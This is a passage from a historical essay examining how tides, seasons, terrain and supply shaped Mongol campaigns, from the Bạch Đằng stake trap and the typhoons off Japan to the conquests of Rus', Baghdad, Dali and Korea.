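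Toghan occupied Thăng Long around the beginning of February 1288 and sent Omar back towards the coast to look for Zhang. Omar did not find him but returned with captured rice, enough to feed the army for less than a month. The generals then advised Toghan to go home while his army was still intact. According to the *Yuan shi*, they argued that the country had no walled towns to hold and no granaries to live on, that the grain ships had not come, and that the weather was already turning hot.

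The Vietnamese chronicle adds that the Trần released prisoners taken from the grain fleet so that they would carry news of its loss to the Yuan camp. If this is true, the defenders were trying to influence the enemy's decision as well as cut off his supplies.

The army does not seem to have been starving when it decided to leave. Like Ghazan's commanders in Syria, Toghan's generals were thinking about the season ahead, and some of them had been through the summer of 1285. Even the full cargo would have lasted only until late May if the army had started eating it at the start of February. The Yuan would then have needed another fleet just as the rains were setting in.

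### Stakes and a falling tide

Toghan took part of the army back to China by land. Omar led the war fleet home down the Bạch Đằng, a tidal river that enters the sea near Hạ Long Bay. Trần Hưng Đạo's men had driven heavy wooden stakes into the riverbed, low enough for high tide to cover them.

On this coast the water rises and falls by 2.6 to 3.6 metres at the largest tides and by 0.5 to 1 metre at the smallest. There is usually one high and one low tide a day, so the water falls for about twelve hours.

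If the water drops three metres over twelve hours at a steady rate, and the tips of the stakes are 2.5 metres below the surface at high water, a warship that needs 1.5 metres of water can pass over them for the first four hours. After that it hits the stakes. A rowing boat that needs only half a metre can still cross for another four hours. These depths are illustrative, but they show how a small Vietnamese boat could lure a bigger ship over the stakes, escape back across them, and return when the bigger ship was stuck. The trap needed a large tide, and the defenders had to bring the enemy to the right place at the right hour.

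The Vietnamese trapped Omar's fleet on 9 April 1288. Their light boats drew it into a fight and then pulled back, and as the tide fell, the heavier ships ran onto the stakes or became trapped behind them. According to *Understanding the Bach Dang Battlefield from recent research results*, by Le, Nguyễn and colleagues, the Vietnamese wanted to stop the fleet from reaching the river mouth. The pointed stakes could damage a hull as well as hold a ship in place. Archaeology Magazine's *The Khan's Lost Fleet* describes how the Vietnamese set nearly 400 trapped ships alight with flaming arrows and burning bamboo rafts. They also captured Omar.

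The Vietnamese chronicle claims more than 400 captured ships. That is possible for a fleet of 500, although it is hard to see how the same ships could also have burned. A common estimate of 80,000 Yuan soldiers killed or captured on the river is much less plausible, because the whole invasion force numbered about 91,000 and many of them were travelling by land with Toghan.

Other troop numbers are also unreliable. In the Vietnamese chronicle, 300,000 Yuan troops attack the base at Vạn Kiếp, north-east of the capital. In the *Yuan shi*, more than 300,000 Vietnamese block Toghan's way home, forcing him to take a detour. Each side probably exaggerated the size of the enemy, the Vietnamese to make their victory greater and the Yuan to excuse their retreat.

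### What the excavated stakes can prove

The river has silted up since 1288, and much of the old battlefield is now dry land. At Yên Giang and Đồng Má Ngựa, on the eastern side of the estuary, archaeologists have uncovered hundreds of stakes in rows. Radiocarbon dates put the wood between 1270 and 1400. This range is too wide to prove that the stakes date from 1288, but it rules out the tenth-century battles on the same river. Together with the written accounts of a trap there, the dates make a strong case that the stakes were used in the 1288 battle.

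Excavators have also found human remains in the stake fields, including a bone with a chop mark. Báo Nghệ An's *New vestiges of the Bach Dang battle discovered* links the remains only loosely to the battle, and the cut bone could have come from another fight.

Cao Quỳ, a village west of the river, is a more doubtful site. Tuoi Tre News (2019) reported the discovery of 27 stakes there, dated between 1270 and 1430, in a dried-up riverbed. The archaeologist Bùi Văn Hiếu argued in VietNamNet's *Ancient war trap shows great campaign by Tran army in 13th century* that the stakes had kept Yuan ships out of a side river, where Trần Hưng Đạo was waiting, and forced them towards the main trap. Báo Hải Phòng cites the historian Vũ Minh Giang, who considers the find compelling evidence that the battlefield covered both sides of the estuary.

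Newer radiocarbon dates contradict this. Five piles from Cao Quỳ and three from nearby Đầm Thượng all date to between 566 and 352 BC, more than 1,600 years before the Mongols. The samples came from the outermost surviving rings, which grew shortly before people cut the trees down. The piles also had flat bases, and some had recesses like those for carpentry joints, so they look more like the foundations of stilt houses than weapons against ships.

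Eight consistent dates and the shape of the piles are better evidence than the site's location near a famous battle. But they do not explain the later dates from 2019, and the site could contain wood from more than one period. Until the conflict is resolved, historians should not use Cao Quỳ to reconstruct the Yuan fleet's route.

Further south, in Ninh Bình, people have recently found stakes in the Vân River. Việt Nam News' *Wooden piles found in Ninh Bình considered military structure from Trần Dynasty* presents a case for a military purpose, based partly on their similarity to stakes from another area where the Trần fought the Yuan. But according to VietNamNet's *Ninh Binh uncovers possible relics of 13th century battlefield*, nobody has yet established their age or use, and they could have been part of a structure for managing water or boats. Cao Quỳ is a good reason to wait until the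 stakes are dated before linking them to the war.

### How much was due to Trần strategy?

The Mongols withdrew in the coolest month in 1258, in the rainy season in 1285, and before the worst heat in 1288, so climate alone does not explain the three withdrawals. Each time, they had failed to capture the ruler and could not count on enough food.

The same army had conquered Dali, in similar country in Yunnan, even though Kublai lost many men to heat and disease on the way. USC US-China Institute's *Crisis and Renewal* attributes the different fates of Dali and Đại Việt largely to politics. The Trần had given the leaders of frontier clans titles and a place in the government, and these leaders stayed loyal when the Mongols came. The head of an estate on the upper Red River warned the court in 1257 that the first envoy had arrived, and then attacked Uriyangkhadai's army on its way home. Such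 loyalty made it much harder for an invader to find food, guides or a safe road.

The Trần also got better at using the country's climate and terrain against the Mongols. In 1258 they mostly escaped and waited. In 1285 they attacked the supply line, but only after the army was deep inside the kingdom. In the third war they stopped the grain at the coast and later used the tide to destroy ships trying to leave. Prolonging the war exposed the invaders to the heat, and choosing where to fight let the defenders make use of the tides.

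The Vietnamese defence was less controlled than this account may suggest. The emperor considered surrender in 1285, and Trần Khánh Dư lost to one fleet before he attacked the other. When the Vietnamese withdrew, some people did not get away, and the Mongols massacred those they found in Thăng Long in both 1258 and 1285. According to the Vietnamese chronicle, the population suffered less in the third war because the loss of the grain made the Mongols leave sooner.

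### Tribute after the victory

Soon after winning the battle, Trần Nhân Tông sent envoys with tribute to the Yuan. To avoid another war, both Đại Việt and Champa accepted what doc.surf describes as the nominal supremacy of the Yuan.

The Trần conceded much less than Kublai had demanded. They had offered tribute since 1258, and they still did not go to his court in person or let a Mongol overseer run their country. Sending gifts was far less of a burden than abandoning the capital a fourth time. Kublai was not satisfied and began preparing another invasion, but he died in 1294 and his successor, Temür, cancelled it.

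## The sea crossing and the storms off Japan

Kublai's losses in Đại Việt were small beside those of the fleet he had sent to Japan in 1281, his second invasion after that of 1274. A typhoon wrecked much of the second fleet, but by then the invaders had spent more than seven weeks failing to establish themselves on the Japanese mainland. The storm of 1274 is much more doubtful, though *The Mongol Invasions of Japan* (Cartwright, 2019) still credits storms with both Japanese victories. The Japanese came to believe that the gods had saved them both times with a storm, the *kamikaze* or "divine wind".

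### Horses, water and wind

Ponies could not graze at sea, so the fleet had to carry their feed and water. By Smith's figures, a month's grass and water for one pony weighed nearly 700 kg, more than twice the animal's own weight. A full tumen's ponies would have needed about 35,000 tonnes, enough to fill more than 1,900 of the river ships that carried grain in Sichuan. Crews could refill their water casks on islands, and the shortest crossing took only a few days. But the army still needed feed until it had won enough land to graze its ponies, and every stall took up space that could have held soldiers.

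The invaders probably brought few horses, though no source gives a reliable number for either invasion. Takezaki Suenaga, a Japanese warrior who fought in both wars, commissioned picture scrolls of his exploits that show most of the invaders on foot. The Mongols therefore had to fight without their usual remounts, while the Japanese warriors, who were also mounted archers, had fresh horses and fodder close by.

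The landing place was also easy to guess. Korea, a Mongol vassal, lies about 200 km from Kyushu, the most south-westerly of Japan's main islands, with the islands of Tsushima and Iki in between. A fleet that followed these islands arrived near Hakata Bay, which had long beaches and was less than a day's march from Dazaifu, the region's seat of government.

The fleet from southern China had to cross about 800 km of open sea. Merchants on that route waited for the south-westerly winds of summer, which would bring an invasion fleet to Japan shortly before the worst of the typhoon season in August and September. Reinforcements would have had to wait for the same winds. Nagasaki Prefecture's education office (2025) points out that texts name the ports the fleets sailed from but not their exact routes, so the straight lines on textbook maps are only schematic.

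### One day at Hakata in 1274

Kublai's envoys had been demanding Japan's submission since 1268, and the shogunate, the military government at Kamakura, had refused to answer. Korean shipyards built the first fleet in about half a year. According to the *Yuan shi*, Kublai ordered 900 vessels: 300 large ships, 300 fast boats and 300 small boats for fetching water. The size of the force is uncertain. The *Yuan shi* puts the army at 15,000 men, while the *Goryeosa*, the official history of medieval Korea, lists 25,000 soldiers from the Yuan, 8,000 Koreans and 6,700 sailors.

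The fleet left Korea in early November, overran Tsushima and Iki, and landed troops at Hakata Bay on about 19 November. The invaders shot in massed ranks and moved to the sound of drums and gongs. They also threw bombs, which, according to nippon.com's *Saved by the Wind?*, terrified the Japanese horses. Royal Armouries' *Kamikaze the Mongol invasions of Japan* describes how the defenders fell back from the bay and prepared to make a stand at Mizuki, an old earthwork in front of Dazaifu.

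That evening the invaders went back to their ships, and by morning they had gone. In the *Goryeosa*, the Korean general Kim Bang-gyeong argued for fighting on, but the Yuan commander thought it unwise to lead tired men against an enemy whose numbers grew every day. One of his deputies had already gone back to the ships with an arrow wound. According to the *Yuan shi*, the army was in disorder and had run out of arrows.

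The early departure from Hakata makes sense for an army that had crossed the sea. On land, Mongol commanders could wait for more arrows or ride out of reach of a stronger enemy, but at Hakata they held no secure ground and their supplies were in Korea. Some historians think Kublai meant the expedition only as a large reconnaissance, which would make the early departure less surprising, but the size of the fleet suggests that he had larger aims.

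### Did a storm hit the first fleet?

The written sources disagree about the storm of 1274.

| Source | How the invasion ended |
|---|---|
| *Yuan shi* | Disorder and a shortage of arrows; no storm |
| *Goryeosa* | A great storm at night drove ships onto rocks; more than 13,500 men did not return |
| Diary of a courtier in Kyoto | Hearsay that a contrary wind had blown the ships home |
| *Hachiman Gudōkun*, a Japanese shrine text | The god Hachiman's white-robed warriors frightened the enemy away; one ship ran aground |

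The *Hachiman Gudōkun* doesn't mention a great storm over Hakata Bay. This is evidence against one, because the text was meant to show that the god Hachiman had saved Japan, and a wrecked fleet would have been ideal support for that claim. But the Korean account is hard to dismiss, because Korea had supplied the ships and many of the men. If its figures are right, about a third of the expedition was lost, although that includes deaths in battle and from disease.

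These accounts fit together best if the commanders decided to leave and then met bad weather on the way home. This would explain why the argument on the ships was about tired troops rather than wrecks. The storm may have been a winter gale rather than a typhoon, since typhoons rarely reach Japan in late November and winter gales are common in the strait between Korea and Kyushu.

### The wall at Hakata Bay

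In 1276 the shogunate ordered the landholders of Kyushu to build a stone wall along Hakata Bay. Each had to build a length in proportion to his land, and in at least one province the rate was about 30 cm of wall per hectare. The finished wall was two or three metres high and about 20 km long.

The wall was meant to stop the invaders from holding a beach, which they had to do before they could bring up siege engines. Men climbing out of boats had a strip of sand in front of the wall, with archers above them. A wall that low would hardly have delayed the army that took Xiangyang, where the besiegers had solid ground for their camps and trebuchets, and years in which to use them. The shogunate could concentrate on fortifying this one bay because the invaders had few other good places to land so close to Dazaifu.

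### Two fleets that missed each other

For the second invasion Kublai could also use the ships and sailors he had taken from the Song. He planned for an eastern fleet from Korea and a much larger southern fleet from China to meet at Iki and attack Kyushu together. History in the Margins' *Blown Away* dates their departures to 22 May and 5 July, and the lunar dates in nippon.com's *750 лет со дня монгольского нашествия (4)* agree. The southern fleet left six weeks after the eastern one and three days after the two were due to meet. Its commander had fallen ill and Kublai had to replace him.

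| Date in 1281 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May | Eastern fleet leaves Korea |
| June | It attacks Tsushima and Iki |
| About 23 June | It reaches Hakata Bay |
| 2 July | Latest date for the two fleets to meet at Iki |
| 5 July | Southern fleet begins to leave China |
| Late July | The fleets meet near Hirado, an island west of Hakata |
| About 12 August | They move to Takashima, an island in the mouth of Imari Bay |
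| 15–16 August | Typhoon |

The eastern fleet sailed into Hakata Bay without waiting for the southern one, but the defenders held the wall and stopped it from landing on the main beaches. Its men occupied Shika, an island connected to the mainland by a sandbar at the mouth of the bay. Japanese warriors attacked them along the sandbar and rowed out at night in small boats to board their ships. After about a week the fleet withdrew to Iki, where the Japanese attacked it again. Bowdoin College's *Mongol Invasions of Japan*, a site based on the work of the historian Thomas Conlan, describes the campaign as fought mostly on islands and at sea. Even a large cavalry force would have been of little use in such fighting.

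Crowded ships in midsummer were also unhealthy. According to the *Goryeosa*, more than 3,000 men died of disease, and some commanders wanted to go home. Kim Bang-gyeong answered that they had brought food for three months and still had a month's supply, so they should wait for the southern fleet. The typhoon came 85 days after the eastern fleet left Korea. By his reckoning, the eastern fleet had almost run out of food by then, unless the southern ships had brought enough to share.

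### The typhoon and the losses

The southern fleet never reached Hakata. It was at anchor off Takashima, with at least part of the eastern fleet, when the typhoon struck on the night of 15 August. According to the *Yuan shi*, the commanders took the ships that could still sail and left the rest of their men behind. Japanese troops then killed or captured those who had reached the shore.

The usual totals for the invasion, 4,400 ships and 140,000 men, are chroniclers' claims, and officials may have counted every boat and every man on the rolls. If both totals are right, the average vessel carried only 32 people, so most of the fleet must have been small craft.

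Estimates of the losses vary just as much. Sasaki's *The Origin of the Lost Fleet of the Mongol Empire* (2008), like many other works, cites a tradition that only one ship in ten survived. Macmillan's textbook *Ways of the World with Sources* suggests that the storm destroyed perhaps 30 per cent of the Korean fleet and 60 to 90 per cent of the Chinese one. The Korean figure has some support in the *Goryeosa*, which records that 19,397 of the 26,989 Koreans who sailed came home, a loss of 28 per cent from all causes. No comparable count exists for the Chinese fleet.

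### Had the Japanese already stopped the invasion?

Conlan's *In Little Need of Divine Intervention* (2001) argues that the Japanese were able to fight the Mongols to a standstill without help from the wind. Conlan translated Suenaga's scrolls together with nearly seventy administrative documents that show how the shogunate organised the defence.

These sources are biased too. Suenaga wanted people to know how brave he had been, and after the first invasion he travelled to Kamakura to demand a reward. But the shogunate expected witnesses to support such claims, so warriors could not invent whole battles. The accounts that credit the storm are no more neutral, because temples and shrines also asked the shogunate for rewards, for prayers that had supposedly brought the wind.

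Conlan's case is strong for the eastern fleet in 1281, which had seven weeks in Japanese waters before the typhoon and never broke through at Hakata. His case is harder to apply to the combined force, which was nominally more than three times as large. The two fleets had been together for only two or three weeks when the storm ended the campaign, and they had not yet tried a major landing on Kyushu. Without the storm, they might have found a weakly defended beach to the west of the wall, or they might have run out of food first, since 140,000 men eat about 140 tonnes a day at a kilogram each.

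### Two layers of sand in Lake Daija

Lake Daija, on the island of Amakusa about 130 km south of Takashima, holds physical evidence of the storms. Only a low beach separates it from the sea. In ordinary years fine mud settles on the lake bed, but a severe coastal flood washes sand and shell over the beach and leaves a dense layer rich in strontium.

Woodruff, Kanamaru and colleagues (2015), in *Depositional evidence for the Kamikaze typhoons*, drilled cores of lake mud that cover about 2,000 years. They identified the layers that typhoons left in 1954 and 1965, then looked for older layers of the same kind. The two most prominent layers in the record lie between 185 and 189 cm down. Radiocarbon dates from above and below them point to the late thirteenth century. In modern times only typhoons of category 3 or higher, with winds of at least 178 km/h, have left such layers in the lake, so Woodruff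 and colleagues think the two medieval storms were probably as strong.

Radiocarbon cannot date the layers to exactly 1274 and 1281, but their spacing is more informative. Mud has built up at an average of about 2.6 mm a year since then, so the four centimetres between the layers represent about fifteen years at most, provided that the floods did not scour any mud away. Two great floods within fifteen years would fit the invasions well. But one layer could date from 1281 and the other from a typhoon a few years earlier or later, unrelated to the invasions.

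Woodruff and colleagues also accept that a tsunami could have left similar layers. They prefer typhoons because early records for the region mention two great typhoons and no large tsunami. This is reasonable for 1281, since nobody doubts the storm, but close to circular for 1274, because historians dispute the written evidence for a typhoon that year. Even an exact date for the layers would not show how strong the wind was at Hakata on one night in November.

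The lake is better evidence of how dangerous these waters were in general. Severe floods were more common there between about 250 and 1600 than they are today. Woodruff, Donnelly and Okusu had earlier studied a lagoon further south in *Exploring typhoon variability over the mid-to-late Holocene*. They also found that the invasions fell in a period of more frequent flooding from the sea, which Kublai's planners could not have known. Woodruff and colleagues link the more frequent flooding to more frequent El Niño years, when warm water in the Pacific tends to steer typhoons towards Japan.

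### The wrecks off Takashima

Fishermen at Takashima had long pulled up pots and weapons in their nets, and archaeologists have searched the seabed there since 1980. They found no hull until 2011, because shipworms eat any timber that mud does not cover. Archaeologists have now confirmed three ships.

| Wreck | Confirmed | Estimated length | Notable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2011 | 27 m | A heavy keel, with planks still in rows on both sides |
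| 2 | 2015 | Just over 20 m | Bulkheads, the cross-walls that divide a hull |
| 3 | 2024 | About 30 m | Timber felled in about 1253; living quarters |

According to Matsuura's board of education (2025), which runs the excavations, all three ships came from southern China. The third wreck lies 18 to 19 metres down, 50 metres from the second. La República's *Arqueólogos encuentran un juego de naipes en un naufragio de la flota* (2026) reports that the October 2026 dig exposed about 15 metres of its stern. Archaeology Magazine's *Playing Cards Found in Mongol Invasion Shipwreck Off Japan* (2026) reports that divers recovered five dice and 29 small gaming cards, which men on board probably used to pass the time.

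A common explanation for the disaster is that Kublai's shipyards built the ships too fast and badly. In an early version of this explanation, recorded in the *Goryeosa*, a Yuan official told Kublai in the 1290s that the southern ships were large but broke when they struck each other, and that Korean ships could still conquer Japan. The lower Korean losses fit his claim, but the Koreans may also have had a better anchorage or crews who knew the coast.

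The excavated hulls look well built. Yoshifumi Ikeda, who excavated the first wreck, reported that its keel is about 50 cm wide and its planks about 10 cm thick. Bulkheads strengthen a ship and can keep a leak from flooding all of it. An Archaeology Magazine article on the fleet cites research by Sasaki and Jun Kimura, who found the Chinese warships far more advanced than European ships of the time.

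The large wrecks may not be typical, however. Sasaki studied the loose timbers from the site and concluded that many came from smaller vessels built along the Yangtze valley, though he could not be certain of their origins. This fits the low average of 32 people per vessel. Even a well-built river boat can be very unsafe in a typhoon.

Some ships may also have been old. *Archaeologists uncover over 700-year-old warship from failed Mongol invasion*, in The Indian Express, describes a study that dated the third wreck's timber to 1253, when the Song still ruled the south. The shipwrights could have stored or reused the wood, but if they built with it soon after felling, the ship was more than 25 years old when it sank. Conlan calls the fleet "ex-Song" in a 2017 review of Sasaki's later book. If the ships were old, age would explain their weakness better than haste.

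The anchors are the most direct evidence of what happened to the fleet. In 1994 archaeologists found four wooden anchors still set in the seabed as their crews had dropped them, so ships had been lying at anchor off this shore. Matsuura's excavation report for 2022 (2023) describes another, which divers raised in October 2022. Its surviving fluke had dug deep into the bottom, so the anchor had apparently held. Because no rope survives, it is unclear whether the ship sank where it lay, struck a neighbour or broke its cable.

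### Why Kublai did not try again

Kublai did not accept the defeat of 1281 as final. In 1283 he ordered new ships and supplies for a third invasion, but the demands for labour and grain caused unrest in southern China. He revived the plan in 1285 but cancelled it early the next year because, according to the *Yuan shi*, Japan had never attacked the Yuan, while Đại Việt was troubling its frontier and should come first. The same southern provinces could not easily supply two overseas wars at once. In 1287 he also had to put down a rebellion by Nayan, a Mongol prince in Manchuria.

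Liu Xuan, one of Kublai Khan's officials, had argued against another invasion of Japan. He saw isolation as the main danger. Even if the fleet met no storm, he wrote, the army would land in a large country where enemies would gather from every side, and if things then went wrong, a relief force could not fly across the sea.

Kublai's officials discussed Japan again in the last years of his reign. His successor, Temür, turned down a proposal for a new attack and in 1299 sent a Buddhist monk as his envoy instead. The Japanese could not know that the danger had passed, and the shogunate kept men on guard at Hakata for decades.

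### Delay and the storm season

Without the wall, the eastern army might have taken the Hakata shore in late June. It could then have landed its men and food and lived off the farms around Dazaifu. A typhoon in August would still have wrecked ships, but it would not have drowned the army, which would have been ashore. By holding the beaches, the defenders kept the invaders on the water and on small islands for another 53 days.

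The southern fleet's late arrival made this worse. If it had reached Iki by 2 July, the combined army would have had about six weeks to force a landing before the typhoon. The fleets met only in late July, when most of that time was gone. The Yuan commanders caused this delay themselves, but it did so much harm because the eastern fleet could not win alone.

Bad luck probably still played a large part in the invaders losing so much in one night. Between 1945 and the study of Lake Daija, only one typhoon of category 2 or above struck the Imari Bay area, in 1985. Even if such storms were several times as common in the thirteenth century, a fleet could have anchored there in most Augusts without meeting one. Weaker storms could also have sunk small river boats, so the risk was higher than this comparison suggests. With a month's food left in July and no harbour of their own, the invaders could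 not have waited much longer for better luck.

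## Where similar conditions did not stop the Mongols

Historians who start from a Mongol failure can nearly always find a swamp, a drought or a storm nearby, because most campaigns met something similar. To show that such conditions caused the failures, they also need to know how often the Mongols won in spite of them. Suppose the Mongols fought on marshy ground in twenty campaigns and lost two. Anyone who studied only the two defeats would find marsh in both, although the Mongols had won the other eighteen.

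In his master's thesis, Pow tested his argument about European walls by looking at Mongol campaigns against settled peoples outside Europe. He found that fortifications were a serious problem there too. But the Mongols eventually took the fortresses in China and Iran, so the comparison explains a delay in Hungary better than a complete withdrawal.

The Mongols succeeded in Rus' in 1237–40, Dali in 1253, Baghdad in 1258 and Korea in 1231–59, though in each campaign they faced an obstacle like those that historians have blamed for failures elsewhere. These cases can show that an obstacle was not enough to stop a Mongol army, but not how much it raised the risk of failure, because they, like the failures, were chosen for their outcome.

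### Winter in the forests of Rus'

The northern principalities of Rus' lay in forest and bog, with little open grazing for spare horses. The Mongols attacked them in winter. Friar Julian, who left the town of Ryazan only weeks before the Mongols destroyed it, warned in *Letter on the Life of the Tartars* (1238) that they had gathered on the borders and were waiting for the ground, rivers and marshes to freeze.

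According to *The Chronicle of Novgorod*, the Mongols advanced on Ryazan on 16 December 1237 and took it five days later. Vladimir fell in early February, and Torzhok on 5 March after a two-week siege. Counting Moscow, Tver and the other places that the chronicler names, they captured at least nine towns in eleven weeks. He doesn't mention ice, but most of these towns stood on rivers, and historians usually assume that the army rode along the frozen water. He writes that the attackers built fences around Ryazan, Vladimir and Torzhok, presumably with timber from the forest that hindered their horses.

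From Torzhok the army went towards Novgorod, the great northern trading city, but turned back about 66 miles (106 km) short of it. History Today's *The Mongols and Europe* suggests that the Mongols feared the spring thaw would make the roads impassable for their horses. *Siege of Kozelsk*, an online encyclopaedia article, mainly blames the difficulty of moving through the woods. The chronicler instead credits God, the cathedral of St Sophia and the prayers of the clergy.

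Novgorod's chroniclers recorded at least one thaw that ended a campaign. In the entry for 1293, the city's troops give up an attack on a Swedish fort because meltwater has flooded the land and left no fodder for the horses. The chroniclers mention no thaw in 1238, but this is weak evidence against a thaw as the reason Batu left, since he may have gone before the snow melted and nobody in Novgorod knew what he feared. Ice could also last into April. On 5 April 1242 the men of Novgorod chased a German army across a frozen lake, although that was after a very cold winter, and a lake can stay frozen after the roads have turned soft.

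Given the dates, it is reasonable to guess that the Mongols turned back from Novgorod because they feared the thaw. At 15 miles a day, they were four or five days from the city and could have arrived about the middle of March. If Novgorod had held out as long as Torzhok, it would have fallen near the end of the month, and the Mongols would have had to go home through the forest during the thaw. But they could also have turned back because their horses were tired or because of their losses at Torzhok. The army then went south and besieged Kozelsk that spring, for seven weeks according to tradition. So the season did not stop it from fighting altogether, though Kozelsk is much closer to the steppe.

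Novgorod escaped destruction but not Mongol rule. Yaroslav, the father of its princes, went to Batu when summoned in 1242, and the city accepted a Mongol census and tax in 1259. If the thaw saved the city, it delayed direct taxation by 21 years. The rest of the conquest took until the end of 1240, when the Mongols captured Kyiv. *The Mongolian Capture of Kiev* explains that the chronicles disagree on the date of the capture.

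The Mongols could manage without much grass in the north because they wanted tribute there. Yurasov distinguishes between campaigns for reconnaissance, destruction meant to make the survivors pay tribute, and annexation. He considers Rus' the clearest example of destruction for tribute. To collect it, the Mongols didn't have to keep a large cavalry force in the forest. They kept their herds on the steppe, ruled through Russian princes and sent an army back when they needed one. They could not do the same in Hungary because Béla never submitted.

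### Batu's camp on the Volga

Pinke and colleagues ask why Batu made his base near the marshy Volga delta if marshes had driven him out of Hungary. Büntgen and Di Cosmo do not answer this in their reply, but they concede that the Mongols might have settled in Hungary under normal conditions. Their argument is therefore limited to an unusually wet spring, and Batu's choice of base is only a weak objection to it.

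Marsh was also a much smaller problem for Batu in the delta because he did not have to stay there all year. William of Rubruck, who visited him in 1253, reported that the Mongols there moved towards colder country between January and August and then came back, so their herds could leave the wet ground. In western Hungary in March 1242, Batu's men had less choice about when to be near marsh, because they were trying to take fortified places in a country that was still fighting them.

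Pinke and colleagues also point to the Ottomans, who occupied the middle of Hungary in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Their large armies continued to operate there even though the weather was often severe, which is evidence that wet, cold years did not make the country impossible to hold. However, the Ottomans relied less on cavalry, as Pinke and colleagues acknowledge, so the comparison is little help in judging whether an army could feed several horses per man.

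The Mongols also invaded the desert region of Iraq, and the timing of their attack on Baghdad largely explains why.

### Baghdad between two summers

Iraq had the same kind of summer that made Syria difficult for a large Mongol army. Di Cosmo and colleagues say the hot, dry season lasted from April to November. Hülegü's forces began their advance in November 1257, closed in on Baghdad in January, and most of them left in March.

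The force besieging Baghdad, including its Armenian, Georgian and Muslim allies, may have had 150,000 soldiers and more than half a million horses. By Smith's figures, 500,000 ponies would have eaten a year's growth from about 820 square miles of good pasture in sixty days. Di Cosmo and colleagues think the surrounding country could support this force because it had rich land and an extensive water system.

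Hülegü arrived at Baghdad on 22 January, and the caliph surrendered on 10 February. If the army had to leave by the start of April, it had fifty days to spare. A siege like the one at Mayyafariqin, which lasted more than a year, would have forced Hülegü to leave a smaller force to continue the blockade or keep his main army in Iraq through the heat. Earlier Mongol attacks on Baghdad had failed in the same climate. Hülegü's winter timetable worked because he had enough men and engineers to take the city quickly.

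When Timur, a later conqueror from Central Asia, invaded Syria in 1401, the winter cold killed 3,000 of his soldiers. But horses could usually winter on lower, warmer ground.

Hülegü attacked Baghdad and Syria two years apart, both times in winter, and both times he took most of his army away in spring. The Mongols kept Baghdad but lost Syria. The dry summer can explain why the main army left, but not why only one conquest lasted. Egypt was close enough to attack the troops who stayed in Syria, while no comparable enemy threatened those in Iraq.

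### Across the mountains to Dali

The kingdom of Dali, in what is now Yunnan, lay behind high mountains and deep river valleys. Möngke wanted it as a base for attacking the Song from the south-west. He also wanted to cut off the Song's supply of Dali horses, which were small and sure-footed, climbed well and needed little food.

Much of the timetable comes from an inscription that Yuan officials put up in 1304. *The Dali Stele* (Lane, 2011) gives a translation in which Kublai's troops set out in September 1252, crossed the Yellow River in December and were in the Liupan Mountains in the north the following April. They crossed the Dadu River in October 1253 and the upper Yangzi, called the Jinsha, in November. They reached Dali in December, fifteen months after setting out, and the final assault took one night.

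Kublai divided the army into three. Uriyangkhadai took the western column through eastern Tibet, another force went through Song territory in Sichuan, and Kublai led the centre along mountain trails between them. Soldiers crossed the freezing Jinsha River holding on to inflated animal skins. Some local chiefs submitted on the way. When the survivors arrived hungry and short of clothing, an official named Sayyid Ajall won Kublai's favour by finding them supplies.

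The losses may have been terrible. Rashid al-Din claims that only two of the ten tumens arrived, or nominally 20,000 men out of 100,000. That figure is hard to believe, because the army still conquered a kingdom. He may have counted units that took other routes or stayed behind as lost, and tumens were often below strength. But Kublai reportedly promised the survivors honours equal to those Chinggis had given his most loyal companions, so the journey must have been unusually hard.

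Politics then made the conquest easier to keep. Two brothers from the Gao family had held most of the power in Dali, and Lane thinks the royal Duan family saw the invasion as a chance to recover it. The king first fled to Kunming, where Uriyangkhadai's men wore down the defenders with seven days and nights of drumming and real or feigned attacks. The Mongols captured him and later gave him back his throne. This was a great advantage that they never had in Đại Việt, where the ruler always got away. By 1257 Yunnan could supply most of Uriyangkhadai's army for the invasion of Đại Việt.

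The inscription praises Kublai for his mercy and does not mention any massacres, but other Chinese accounts describe mass killing under Uriyangkhadai. Lane cites the historian John Herman, who argues that ruling through local collaborators left the region unstable long after the conquest. The Mongols lost more than a year and many men because of the mountains, and the shortage of loyal local officials was a problem for much longer.

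### Korea and the court on the island

Mountains and the sea gave Korea's defenders time. The Mongols invaded Goryeo, the Korean kingdom, in 1231, and the next year its military rulers moved the king and court to Ganghwa, an island off the west coast. The channel is only about a kilometre wide in places, but it has powerful tides and broad mudflats, and the Mongols never took the island by force. Ships could still bring grain to the island from the south. The government also told people on the mainland to take refuge in mountain fortresses and on other islands.

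The Mongols kept coming back, and the channel that protected the court did not protect the farmers who fed it. The attacks stopped for several years in the 1240s, during succession disputes in the empire, and were at their worst in the 1250s. According to the *Goryeosa*, the Mongols carried off more than 200,000 people in 1254 alone.

In 1258 rivals killed the last ruler from the Choe family, which had led the resistance, and in 1259 the crown prince went to the Mongols to submit. The king's dynasty kept its throne. The court did not return to the mainland until 1270, and soldiers who rejected the peace fought on until 1273.

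Submission took 28 years, and getting the court off the island took another 11. Geography was only part of the reason. The Choe rulers also had reason to continue the war, because peace with the Mongols could restore the king's power at their expense. The change of government in 1258 removed that obstacle, though the channel was still as hard to cross.

The Trần in Đại Việt also escaped by water and ended their war by offering tribute, but they conceded far less than Korea did. One likely reason is that a Mongol army could return overland to Korea much more easily than to the Red River delta. Korea bordered Mongol-held Manchuria, and its cold, dry winters suited Mongol horses. If Kublai had been able to invade Đại Việt as often, the Trần might eventually have accepted harsher terms.

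### Delays, caps and seasons

Physical limits did not all affect the Mongols in the same way. The table sorts them by their main effect.

| Main effect | Limit | How the Mongols tried to meet it | Cost or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed conquest | Mountains around Dali | Three columns and help from local rulers | Fifteen months and heavy losses |
| Delayed conquest | Island and mountain refuges in Korea | Repeated invasion, then negotiation | 28 years |
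| Delayed conquest | River defences in southern China | Infantry, ships and siege engineers | About thirteen years of full-scale war |
| Capped the force that could stay | Little grazing in northern Rus' | Tribute through local princes | No large garrison needed |
| Capped the force that could stay | Summer grass and water in Syria | A small garrison | Defeat by the Mamluks |
| Opened and closed with the season | Frozen ground in Rus' | Winter campaigns | Perhaps the retreat from Novgorod |
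| Opened and closed with the season | Heat in Iraq | Attack in January, departure in March | Little time for a long siege |
| Opened and closed with the season | Heat and rain in Đại Việt | Winter invasions, later with a grain fleet | Withdrawal each time |
| Opened and closed with the season | Winds and typhoons off Japan | Two fleets due to meet in early summer | Late meeting and shipwreck |

Some limits belong in more than one group. Syria's summer limited the size of the garrison and set the date by which the main army had to leave. If Büntgen and Di Cosmo are right, the marshes of Hungary were a seasonal limit in 1242, whereas the shortage of grass that Sinor proposed would have permanently limited the size of an army there.

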